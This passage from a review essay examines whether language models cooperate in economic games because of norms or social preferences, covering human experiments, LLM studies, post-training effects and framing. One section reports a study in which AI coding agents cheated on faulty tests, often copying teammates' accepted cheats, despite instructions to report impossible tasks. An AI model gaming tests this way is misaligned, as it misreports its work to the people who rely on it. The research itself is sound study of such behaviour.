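| Defect | 5 − 2 = 3 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

Cooperating is now at least as good as defecting whatever the partner does. If the penalty for defecting is between 1 and 2, the player, like a moderate altruist, cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators.

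A conditional norm removes this oddity. Under the norm "don't exploit a cooperator", defecting reduces a player's utility by *c* only if the partner cooperates. If the partner cooperates with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth (5 − *c*)*q* + (1 − *q*). Cooperating is at least as good if *c* ≥ 1 + 1/*q*. A player with a *c* of 3 therefore cooperates only if it estimates that its partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

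These utilities are exactly those of an inequality-averse player with a guilt weight of 0.6 and no envy, so nobody could tell the two apart from their choices in this game alone. Their choices can differ when the stakes change, because guilt grows with the gap between the payoffs while the penalty for breaking the norm stays at 3. If every payoff is ten times larger, the inequality-averse player behaves as before, but the norm-follower defects because exploiting a cooperator now gains 20 points, which is more than the penalty.

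### What can look like a norm

A habit can produce the same behaviour as a norm. But a habit depends on a familiar cue, so it tends to disappear when the situation looks different, even if the norm would still apply. A model that cooperates in round 10 because it cooperated in the previous nine rounds may have only a habit.

Obedience is harder to separate from norm-following in chat models, since developers train them to follow instructions. If a prompt contains the sentence "players should cooperate", researchers can delete it and see whether the model still cooperates. It should if it was following a norm it already had.

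Fear of sanctions predicts good conduct only while somebody can observe and punish the player. In a public goods game with fines, a player may contribute out of fear or because of a norm, but of the two, only a norm can explain a contribution in an anonymous single round. Sanctions and norms still often occur together because, as Krupka and Weber acknowledge, sanctions can help to create or maintain a norm.

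Researchers can distinguish a norm from a social preference by keeping the payoffs the same and changing what the player must do to get them.

### Same payoffs, different actions

Krupka and Weber did this with two dictator games. In one, the dictator started with $10 and the other person with nothing, and the dictator could give any whole number of dollars. In the other, both started with $5, and the dictator could give or take up to $5. Both games allow the same eleven final divisions, so a utility that depends only on payoffs predicts the same choices in both.

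The researchers first measured the norm. They described one of the games to 199 people who would not play it and asked them to rate how socially appropriate each action was. Raters earned a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen question matched the most common answer in their session, which gave them a reason to report the shared view and not their own. Four of the eleven divisions show the pattern:

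| Dictator's and recipient's final amounts | Giving game | Rating | Taking game | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | Give nothing | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Take nothing | 0.93 |

Raters judged ending up with $6 mildly appropriate if the dictator gave $4 and mildly inappropriate if the dictator took $1. Krupka and Weber predicted from these ratings that more people would choose the equal split in the taking game than in the giving game, and that those who didn't would more often take everything.

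A separate group of 106 dictators then played for real money, dividing the notes between envelopes in a hallway where nobody could see who gave what. Both predictions were correct. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% chose the equal split in the giving game and 37% in the taking game. Among those who kept more than half, 40% left the recipient with nothing in the giving game and 52% in the taking game.

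Krupka and Weber estimated from choices like these that people will give up about $5 to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one. They describe this price as fairly stable. It was $5.66 in their own experiment and $5.68 in another, but $2.67 in John List's experiment with a taking option, where the estimate was less precise.

A second hard case comes from the other experiment, in which dictators could keep $10 without playing, and the recipient would then never find out that there had been a game. Raters scored leaving this way at −0.07 and playing but keeping $10 at −0.82. Average sharing fell by about half when dictators could leave. This is weaker evidence for a norm than the taking game because leaving also changed what the recipient knew, so a dictator who merely dislikes disappointing people would leave too.

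The ratings do not seem to depend on who gives them. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found much the same norms among dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game.

### Are social preferences really norms?

If norms explain why generosity varies between dictator games, they may also explain why people are generous in the first place. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *Norms Make Preferences Social*, argue that they do. Their argument has four premises:

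1. People's generosity changes with the context even when the relevant payoffs stay the same, so a fixed taste for certain distributions cannot explain it.
2. What people consider appropriate changes with the context in the same way.
3. People differ in how much it costs them to break a rule, and each person brings this sensitivity from one situation to the next.
4. People who follow a costly rule that helps nobody are also more cooperative wherever a norm calls for cooperation.

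They conclude that people who seem to care about others' payoffs are mostly following norms that happen to favour sharing.

List's experiments and the hidden-payoff experiment of Dana and colleagues support the first premise, and Krupka and Weber's ratings support the second. To test the other two, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov built a new task. Each participant started with €8 and walked a figure on a screen past five red traffic lights, losing 8 cents per second. Each light turned green after five seconds, but participants could walk on without waiting. The instructions stated: "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green."

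Waiting at all five lights cost €2 and benefited nobody, so neither a selfish player nor an altruist had any reason to do it. Even so, 62.5% of participants waited every time. Without the sentence about the rule, only 12.5% did.

The researchers then had participants play a ten-round public goods game in groups of four. Without telling the participants, the researchers grouped the people who had waited longest (the rule-followers) together and the people who had waited least (the rule-breakers) together. Both kinds of group began by contributing about 58% of their money. By the last round, the rule-followers were contributing 64% and the rule-breakers 29%. In randomly assigned groups, contributions fell from 60% to just over 40%.

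The random groups also help to rule out the idea that people who wait at traffic lights are simply kinder. A kind person should contribute more in any group, but in these groups waiting time did not predict how much an individual gave. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov infer that the norm is to contribute as long as others do, so a rule-follower stops when grouped with rule-breakers. The direct evidence for this is weak, because rule-followers responded only slightly more to others' contributions and the difference could be due to chance.

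Other games gave partial support. In the trust game, rule-followers returned more money but did not send more. In the dictator game, the 10% of dictators who had waited longest gave nearly twice as much as the 10% who had waited least, but each group had only seven people.

Critics can reply that a norm is too flexible an explanation. If rule-followers had given more in every group, the norm could have been "always contribute" instead of "contribute if others do". Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept that no theory yet identifies a game's norm in advance. Appropriateness ratings for their games largely agreed with their interpretation, but they collected these ratings after seeing the results.

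Some evidence also supports social preferences. In dictator games, James Andreoni and John Miller (2002) varied how much the recipient gained from each token the dictator gave up. Most people's choices were consistent enough to fit a stable utility function over the two players' payoffs, and some people gave more when the recipient gained more per token. A norm of equal sharing doesn't explain a dictator who hands over almost everything because the recipient gains more from it. A norm such as "do the most good" would explain this, but following it is hard to distinguish from caring about the total payoff.

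The two explanations also overlap. Raters may consider it inappropriate to keep $10 because they care about the person who gets nothing, and Kimbrough and Vostroknutov note that every theory of fairness presupposes some norm about what is fair. Their traffic-light experiment is convincing evidence that people will give up money to follow a rule that helps nobody, but it does not establish the further claim that social preferences are nothing but norms.

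The traffic-light task would be a poor test of whether a chat model is sensitive to norms. To the objection that participants waited only to please the experimenter, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov reply that wanting to meet such expectations is a form of sensitivity to norms. That is reasonable for people, most of whom have no special training in following experimenters' instructions, but a chat model has a great deal of such training, so its waiting would probably reflect obedience. The simpler version in Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2018), *A portable method of eliciting respect for social norms*, would have the same problem. Participants are told that "the rule is" to choose the lower-paying of two actions, and people in five countries behaved similarly.

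### How models judge people who help or refuse

One alternative is to ask models what they approve of. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 short stories in which one person either helps another, for instance with money or food, or refuses. In each prompt, they also told the model whether it had previously considered the recipient good or bad, and asked it to call the person who helped or refused "good" or "bad".

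When the recipient was good, every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. When the recipient was bad, the models disagreed. Researchers who study reputation have names for the four consistent ways to judge these cases:

| Norm | Helping a bad person | Refusing to help a bad person |
|---|---|---|
| Image score | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
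| Stern judging | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

Most models fell between image score and simple standing. They approved of anyone who helped but differed on whether it was acceptable to refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. Newer and larger models were generally closer to simple standing, which takes the recipient's reputation into account.

Models from the same developer could still differ widely. Llama 2 13B mixed simple standing with image score, Llama 3.1 8B mixed image score with shunning, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only one of the 21 models close to stern judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed near image score across almost all names and stories, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged quite differently. Pires and colleagues conclude that similar training methods and goals don't guarantee similar norms. They see the norms as an unplanned by-product of training.

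A simple social preference does not easily explain these judgements. The helper gives up the same amount and the recipient gains the same amount whether the recipient is good or bad, so a judge who looked only at payoffs would treat both cases alike, but most of the models treated them differently. However, a model that approves of an action may not take it, and the models gave up nothing by condemning someone who refused to help. Many models' judgements also changed with the people's names and with what they needed.

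The researchers simulated 100 people who choose whether to help one another and copy strategies with high payoffs, to see how such judgements might affect a society. If everyone shares the same opinion of each person, people help in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image score and 24% under shunning. If people form their own opinions and disagree, Llama 3.3 70B's norm produces almost no cooperation, because one person's justified refusal looks selfish to another.

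Pires and colleagues also told four models that their verdicts could influence others and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four models' verdicts moved towards image score, the norm that rates helping as good and refusing as bad, regardless of the recipient. When reputations are shared, this norm is far from the best for maximising cooperation. The models seem to have chosen the rule that sounds most cooperative without working out its consequences.

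### When the wrong act pays more

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested how nine models acted in MoralSim, a set of repeated games where the most profitable action in each round was also morally wrong. The prompts didn't give the models a goal, and the partner was a script that either always cooperated or always defected.

The researchers used three stories. In the first, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them. In the second, two AI companies can train on private user data. In the third, two makers of a cleaning product sold as environmentally safe can secretly use a cheaper, harmful formula. The researchers presented each story as both a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and also ran a neutral version of each game.

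In the privacy dilemma, for example, 88 new customers might be available in a month. If both companies respect privacy, each gets 44. If only one violates it, that company gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both violate it, a scandal shrinks the market and each gets 30.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, counting partial contributions in the public goods game as fractions:

| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
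|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 7.9% |

All nine models cooperated more when defecting was plainly wrong, but none did so consistently. This could reflect a norm, or a social preference that extends beyond the players to the users and the environment that defection would harm.

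The contract story separates these explanations better, because cheating hurts only the partner. The story also produced the most cooperation overall. In its public goods version, the partners pay the earnings they report into a pool, which doesn't grow, and split the total equally. If a model with earnings of 93 reports everything and a partner with 78 reports nothing, the model ends up with 46.5 and the partner with 124.5.

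An altruist would accept this only if it valued the partner's money at least as much as its own, and an inequality-averse player would never accept it. Yet GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini all reported their full earnings to a partner that always reported nothing. In the neutral version, they gave such a partner 8%, 31% and 0%, respectively. Self-interest can't explain this honesty either, because the partner never responded to it. A rule such as "keep your contracts" explains it well, although the models may also have read the contract as an instruction for the character they were playing.

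But the rule did not carry over to the prisoner's dilemma version of the same story, where the prompt listed "report zero earnings" as one of two options. There, GPT-4o was honest with a cheating partner in only 7% of rounds. When its partner was honest, DeepSeek-R1 reported all its earnings in the public goods game but none in the prisoner's dilemma. Backmann and colleagues suggest that listing the dishonest option may make it seem legitimate. If so, what the models treat as appropriate depends on small cues about what the situation permits.

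Some of the norms were also easy to override. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always respected privacy when its rival did, but it did so in only 2% of rounds once the prompt warned that a company earning less than 20 would go bankrupt. All nine models cooperated less under this threat. We would expect such a drop if the models gave the norm limited weight, just as people break promises when keeping their word would ruin them.

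GPT-4o respected privacy more often with a rival that always violated it (75% of rounds) than with one that never did (40%). This fits a fixed aversion to doing wrong, because violating privacy brings a smaller gain against a violator. With 88 customers, it gains 8 customers against a violator and 22 against a respectful rival. Conditional cooperation would produce the opposite pattern, but altruism would produce the same one. The 40% figure also comes from only five runs, whose results varied widely.

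### Cheating that spreads among agents

In MoralSim, a model could see what its partner did but had little evidence of what anyone approved of. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, varied the evidence agents had of both what others did and what others approved of, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents were doing programming work, not playing a social dilemma, and cheating took nothing from their teammates. The results therefore bear on how agents come to break a rule, and only indirectly on why they cooperate in games.

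Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Even so, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments.

Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code, which an automatic check labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The first cheats in these teams were spontaneous, so some of this gap may be because some problems were easier to cheat on. When Vaid planted the records instead, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%.

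The 44% is high because the instructions for teams explained that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. That sentence alone made many agents cheat, even with no teammates and nothing in the record. Other experiments changed what agents saw of others' conduct and how the system had responded to it:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No cheat, no statement about acceptance | 6% |
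| No cheat, but a statement that passing code is accepted | 44% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 96% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Unlabelled code from six neighbours, at least one of them cheating | 44% |
| Unlabelled code from six neighbours, none of them cheating | 2% |

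The rates come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. The large differences suggest that both of Bicchieri's expectations matter. Apparent approval of cheating led to cheating even when nobody else had cheated, and others' cheating had the same effect when nobody had approved of it. Disapproval weakened the influence of others' cheating but did not remove it, much as Bicchieri and Xiao's dictators followed what others did over what others thought right.

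Vaid also offers a less social explanation. A cheat in the record shows an agent how to pass an otherwise impossible test, and the word "accepted" confirms that the method works. Two results support this. Lone agents cheated more after seeing a working cheat with no author, and naming an accepted teammate as the author made no difference. Agents who had seen no cheating to imitate also cheated more after seeing six honest teammates fail (14%) than when the record was empty (0%). Learning that honest work fails probably made the forbidden solution more attractive.

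Objections from teammates reduced cheating, which is easier to explain if the agents were following a norm. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the rule, only 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. The agents seem to have given the system's verdict more authority than a teammate's reminder of the rule they had all received.

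Claude Opus 5.5 was not open to this influence. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. A rule that holds whatever others do or approve of is closer to Bicchieri's personal moral rule than to her social norm. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why this model had such a rule.

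## What training does to cooperation

A common explanation of cooperation, similar to Vaid's explanation of Claude's honesty, is that post-training (all training after pretraining) taught models to be agreeable and fair. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026), which presents a system for describing behavioural problems in AI models, gives cooperation that comes from helpfulness training as an example of a trained tendency. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) similarly says that human raters approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, and that training favours them.

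The idea that post-training teaches cooperation is plausible, but the behaviour of a finished chatbot can't confirm it, because the model may have learned to cooperate from its pretraining text. A better test compares versions of one model before and after each stage of post-training. If the idea is right, cooperation should rise from Base to SFT or from SFT to Aligned in most model families.

### Seven families of models

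Liu and colleagues ran this test on 21 checkpoints, three from each of seven families. The models are small, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers told them in the prompt that there was a 99% chance of another round and asked for the highest long-run total. The models wrote a short rationale before each move and could see either the last 2 rounds or the last 40.

The researchers used 84 sets of payoffs across seven games. Three were versions of the public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. The other four were:

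- **Common-pool game:** Three players each take a little or a lot from a shared resource, and every unit is worth less the more they take in total.
- **Donation game:** Each of three players can pay a cost to give the other two a benefit.
- **Volunteer's dilemma:** All three players benefit if at least one of them pays for it.
- **Assurance game:** Players who join a project earn more than those who stay out, but only if enough players join.

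In the last two games, cooperating can also be the selfish choice. A player gets a higher payoff by volunteering if nobody else will, and by joining if enough others do.

The table shows average cooperation rates when the models could see 40 rounds. The last column shows how many percentage points cooperation fell as the researchers increased the sacrifice it required or reduced its reward.

| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned | Fall as cooperation pays less (Base / SFT / Aligned) |
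|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% | 2.9 / 9.8 / 10.5 |
| Common pool | 65% | 31% | 23% | 2.6 / 4.6 / 4.2 |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% | −0.2 / 1.8 / 2.3 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% | 9.8 / 10.2 / 12.8 |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% | 0.0 / 7.7 / 12.0 |

On average, the post-trained versions cooperated less than Base in all five games and in the trust game, but more in the traveller's dilemma. In that game, higher claims are more cooperative. On a scale from 0 for the lowest claim to 100 for the highest, Base models claimed about 40, SFT models 67 and Aligned models 62.

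The post-trained models also responded more to payoffs, but still weakly. In the public goods game, when the loss from contributing a point tripled from 0.2 to 0.6 points, their cooperation fell by only about 10 percentage points.

The donation game is a better test of altruism, because the benefit to others shrank while the giver gave up the same number of points. For each point given up, the other two players together received 2.4 points at most and 1.1 at least. An altruist who values others' points at 0.6 of its own would give when they received 2.4 and keep its points when they received 1.1. The post-trained models' giving fell by only about 2 percentage points, which is little sign of such a preference. But they gave less than 20% of the time even when giving did the most good, so the rate could not have fallen by much.

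Showing the models more history widened the gap between the stages. When models saw 40 past rounds instead of 2, cooperation fell by about 1 percentage point for Base models, 8 for SFT models and 11 for Aligned models, averaged over the six two-option games. Both post-trained versions declined more than Base in six of the seven model families. Most of the difference was already there after SFT, when the models had only been trained to imitate demonstrations. The further drop from SFT to Aligned could be due to chance.

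Liu and colleagues suggest that retaliation may lead to more retaliation. A model that stops cooperating after a defection gives its partner a reason to stop too, and a long history keeps old defections in the prompt. *The Memory Curse* supports this explanation. In its experiments, cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. When the researchers kept the prompt the same length but replaced the real history with an invented one full of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned, so prompt length alone cannot explain the decline.

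### Were the Base models cooperating at all?

An average of 58% in the public goods game suggests that Base models have moderate goodwill, but hardly any of them behaved that way. The results for each family, again with 40 visible rounds, look very different:

| Family | Public goods: Base | SFT | Aligned | Donation: Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% | 100% | 5% |
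| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% | 96% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 (built on Llama) | 98% | 38% | 30% | 89% | 6% |
| Zephyr (built on Mistral) | 48% | 54% | 89% | 48% | 15% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% | 42% | 35% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% | 1% | 3% |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% | 2% | 1% |

Three Base models contributed in almost every round of the public goods game, whatever the payoffs. SmolLM2's Base version also cooperated about 99% of the time or more in the other four games in the first table. But in the traveller's dilemma it made claims close to the lowest allowed, which is the least cooperative choice. Concern for others can't explain both results, but a bias towards a certain label or the first option listed might.

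Zephyr's Base version cooperated about 48% of the time in both games at every payoff level. This is close to chance, so it probably reflects noise rather than a preference for cooperation.

The average fall in the public goods game therefore comes entirely from the three families that started near 100%. In the other four, the Aligned version contributed more than the Base version, and in Zephyr it contributed nearly twice as much. But Zephyr's cooperation in the donation game fell from 48% to 15%. A model can stop picking the cooperative option indiscriminately without becoming selfish, so I would not conclude from the averages that post-training makes models less kind. They are better evidence that it makes a model's choices depend more on the game.

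Some Base models did respond to what had happened. With the longer history, cooperation fell by about 8 percentage points in InternLM2's Base version and 6 points in Nemotron-Cascade's.

### Single decisions, long games and last rounds

Preference or reward training can also appear to make models kinder or less kind, depending on whether researchers test single decisions or repeated play. In one-shot public goods games, Aligned models contributed about 9 percentage points more often than SFT models, but in repeated play with 40 visible rounds, they contributed about 1 point less often. In the volunteer's dilemma, Aligned models volunteered 3 points more often in one-shot games and 7 points less often in repeated play, and the difference shifted in that direction in all seven model families.

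Liu and colleagues also gave every checkpoint the same scripted histories and changed only the instructions about the future. In one version, they said the current round was the last. In the other, they said there was a 99% chance of another round, in which players would see the current move, and asked for the highest long-run total.

In the common-pool game, the prospect of more rounds raised restraint by 6 percentage points in Base models, 14 in SFT models and 25 in Aligned models. We would expect this pattern if post-training made models better at strategic self-interest. The other games support this explanation much less. In the public goods game, the models contributed about 74% of the time in the last round and 73% when more rounds were likely. In the traveller's dilemma, the prospect of more rounds lowered their claims by 13 points on the 100-point scale, although it should make cooperation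 more attractive.

Another test compared models with and without access to records saved from real games. Even when the prompt announced the last round of a public goods game, SFT models contributed about 16 percentage points less often when they could see the records, and Aligned models about 12 points less often. A selfish player would contribute nothing in the last round, whatever the records showed. The result fits a rule such as "contribute if the others have contributed". The effect varied widely between model families, especially for the Aligned models, so the averages are uncertain.

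The stages of post-training also affect cooperation differently. In Nemotron-Cascade, which the researchers tested at seven stages, cooperation with the longer history fell from 54% in the base model to 39% after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The next stage rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers, such as their format, and cooperation rose to 56%. After further training in mathematics, programming and software repair, it returned to 54%. Training with no obvious connection to fairness can evidently change cooperation as much as training on human preferences does, at least in this family.

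### Less like people, in some games

If post-training teaches models how people ought to behave, it should make them worse at predicting what people actually do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested this on nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. They measured the probability each model gave to the response a person chose.

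Post-trained models were worse at predicting people than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average drop was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models were getting better.

One possible reason is that post-training makes answers less varied, so a model gives too little probability to unusual human choices. But Binz and colleagues found that after post-training, the model's most probable answer also matched people's choices less often, which a loss of variety alone would not explain.

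Their experiments cover a wide range of tasks, and the largest gaps are in language and reasoning, so the result is only weak evidence about generosity. Shapira and colleagues studied strategic games. They tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and two repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons, but in one-shot games the post-trained model did better in 57 of 71.

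The post-trained models' predictions in one-shot games were also closer to the Nash equilibrium. This seems to conflict with the idea that training favours cooperative answers, because the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Post-training may teach models the textbook answer at least as much as the cooperative one. But predicting what others will do is a different task from choosing a move, and only some of the games were social dilemmas.

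### Training a model to be selfish or Kantian

Ordinary post-training changes many things at once, which makes it hard to trace a change in cooperation to any one lesson. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, therefore trained two versions of GPT-4o towards utility functions that they wrote down in advance. The selfish version should maximise its own expected payoff. The other should follow a utility inspired by the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow:

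utility = (1 − κ) × expected own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The weight κ (kappa) was 0.5. The formula resembles a norm because it scores a strategy by what would happen if everyone used it. It gives no weight to the partner's points, so it is not altruism.

Suppose the payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the partner cooperates with probability *q*. The two choices are then worth:

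Cooperate: (1 − κ) × 3*q* + κ × 3

Defect: (1 − κ) × (4*q* + 1) + κ × 1

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if κ ≥ (1 + *q*) / (3 + *q*). The threshold is one third if the partner is certain to defect and one half if the partner is certain to cooperate. A player with a κ of 0.5 can therefore cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do.

The training data came from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's move. Each version learned from 400 examples with different payoffs. Each example contained the rules, a step-by-step calculation and the best strategy for both roles. The calculations assumed that opponents behave like the people in an earlier experiment, who were expected to cooperate 33% of the time as first mover and, as second mover, 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection. For most examples, the researchers chose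 payoffs where other kinds of player, such as altruists, would choose differently.

The researchers then tested both versions on the same kind of game and on two games that were not in the training data:

| Choice | People | Original GPT-4o | Selfish version | Kantian version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as first mover | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Cooperates after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
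| Cooperates after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: accepts an unequal offer | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

Training on 400 examples was enough to stop GPT-4o from ever reciprocating cooperation in the game it had trained on. When a prompt described either of the two preferences instead, the model still cooperated often.

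The Kantian version also learned more than "always cooperate". When the payoffs were 90 for exploiting a cooperator, 45 for mutual cooperation, 15 for mutual defection and 10 for being exploited, it repaid cooperation only 32% of the time. This is consistent with the formula, because if everyone cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second, each player would get 10 in one role and 90 in the other, for an average of 50, compared with 45 from mutual cooperation.

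Training worked less well for the selfish version, which always cooperated as first mover, even when its own stated beliefs made defecting the better choice. With payoffs of 90, 65, 25 and 10, for example, the expected payoff under those beliefs is about 36 for cooperating and 56 for defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training data caused this, because cooperating first was the best choice in many of the examples. The model seems to have copied a frequent answer without learning the reason for it.

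In the ultimatum game, the selfish version rejected every offer of 15 points, although rejecting left it with only 10. In the trust game, it returned money more than half the time. Neither choice maximises the model's payoff, so its selfishness did not carry over well to new games.

The researchers also tested the models on two tasks very different from the training data. In the first, they asked how willing the models were to buy a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save a larger number of people. The selfish version's willingness was 20% if a relative was in the car and 87.5% if a coworker was. The Kantian version's willingness was about 66% in both cases, but the original GPT-4o gave similar answers (66% and 71%), so the training may have contributed little to this consistency.

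In the second task, two copies of a model set prices for competing firms. The competitive price was 1.47, and the price that would maximise the firms' joint profit was 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, the original GPT-4o charged 1.84 on average, the selfish version 1.73 and the Kantian version 1.64. When the prompt stressed undercutting, the Kantian version charged 1.44, slightly below the competitive price. Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with Kantian preferences.

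But their formula predicts that a Kantian seller should charge more than a selfish one, because a seller that considers what it would earn if its competitor charged the same price should move towards 1.93. The model may have learned a looser idea of good conduct that includes fair prices for customers. The researchers ran each pairing only three times per prompt, so the differences may be less stable than they look.

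### Training through play

A model can also learn from the results of its own games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, had open models play three kinds of social dilemma and rewarded each agent only for its own points. They used a standard form of reinforcement learning that doesn't account for the partner learning too. Models that started out cooperative became greedy in all three games. Developers could produce this result unintentionally, just by training each agent to do its job well.

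The researchers then tried a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent would normally expect. Standard training makes actions with a high advantage more common. Advantage Alignment adds another term to the score of each action:

own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own earlier advantages

The sum gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the whole term. The new term reinforces actions that help the partner when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly. Agents trained this way cooperated with cooperative partners, punished greedy ones and resisted exploitation by an agent that was still learning. Without this training and using little reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B cooperated too readily, and greedy agents exploited it. Backmann and colleagues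 cite earlier studies in which moral training encouraged cooperation but could similarly leave models open to exploitation.

These agents appear to follow a norm of reciprocity, but they are trained to increase their own long-run reward by taking their partner's reactions into account. A model can therefore learn a reciprocal rule from purely selfish rewards, and it might then keep following the rule even where doing so no longer increases its reward.

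*The Memory Curse* used a gentler intervention, training Mistral 7B on written reasoning about the long-term consequences of choices in a public goods game. After training, with 80 rounds of history visible, the model's cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in four games, three of which were not in the training data. The researchers selected the training examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but 98% ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned either to think ahead or simply to cooperate.

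### Published principles

Some developers publish the principles they want their models to follow. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under this constitution, when Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. Claude should also be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and it may be suspicious of agents that show ill intent. Anthropic recommends the golden rule and similar ideas as useful guides, which resemble the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

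OpenAI's Model Spec deals mainly with whose instructions a model should follow. By default, a model should treat instructions in quoted text or tool output as information, not commands. This would normally cover messages from another company's agent. This rule protects the user but gives little guidance on how generous the model should be towards that agent.

Claude's behaviour partly matches its constitution. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 usually returned cooperation and almost never cooperated after a defection. This is roughly how a model would play if it were courteous to courteous players and suspicious of hostile ones. It is also very close to tit-for-tat, which any model could have learned from books and articles about game theory.

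The timing is another reason for caution, because Li and Shirado had already found Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperating in nearly every one-shot dilemma in 2025, before the new constitution came out. However, Anthropic had trained earlier models on earlier principles. The principles also fit several kinds of behaviour. For example, a model that bargained hard but politely could satisfy the passage on negotiation as well as a generous one could. Some of Claude's behaviour, such as its greater willingness to share with agents labelled as Claude, has no basis in the text.

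A convincing test would give two copies of the same Base model the same post-training, except that only one would be trained on the passages about other agents. If that copy then treated its partners differently from the other copy in unfamiliar games, the passages would be the likely cause.

### Which trained norms remain plausible

Post-training did not generally make the small open models that Liu and colleagues tested more cooperative. It could still do so for large commercial models, but outsiders can't check because the developers do not release the Base versions.

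A conditional norm fits the evidence better. A model that has learned to return cooperation and withdraw it after a defection could cooperate in a single decision and still end up in long cycles of retaliation. In the final round, it would also respond to its partners' record, whereas a selfish player would not. The main difficulty with this explanation is that post-training also makes models better at following a game's rules. The Base models may have learned the same norm from pretraining text but been unable to apply it reliably, in which case post-training revealed the norm rather than created it.

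Developers can train a model to cooperate or not to with surprisingly little data, but controlling which rule it learns is much harder. Lu and colleagues trained a model on 400 calculations of self-interest, and it still turned down 15 points to keep 10.

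## How framing and priming change behaviour

Framing means changing how a game is described without changing its payoffs. The same trained model can cooperate under one description and defect under another. Priming means showing the model material before its decision, such as a text or a picture, that makes certain ideas salient without changing the payoffs. Both make it harder to infer a model's motive, since a model that looks generous in one prompt may look selfish in the next.

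### What researchers change, and what the change may do

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The game's name | "Community Game" or "Wall Street Game" |
| The names of the actions | "Cooperate" and "Defect", or two colours |
| The background story | Two friends seek a compromise, or two chief executives meet |
| The instructed goal | "Maximize your own number of points" |
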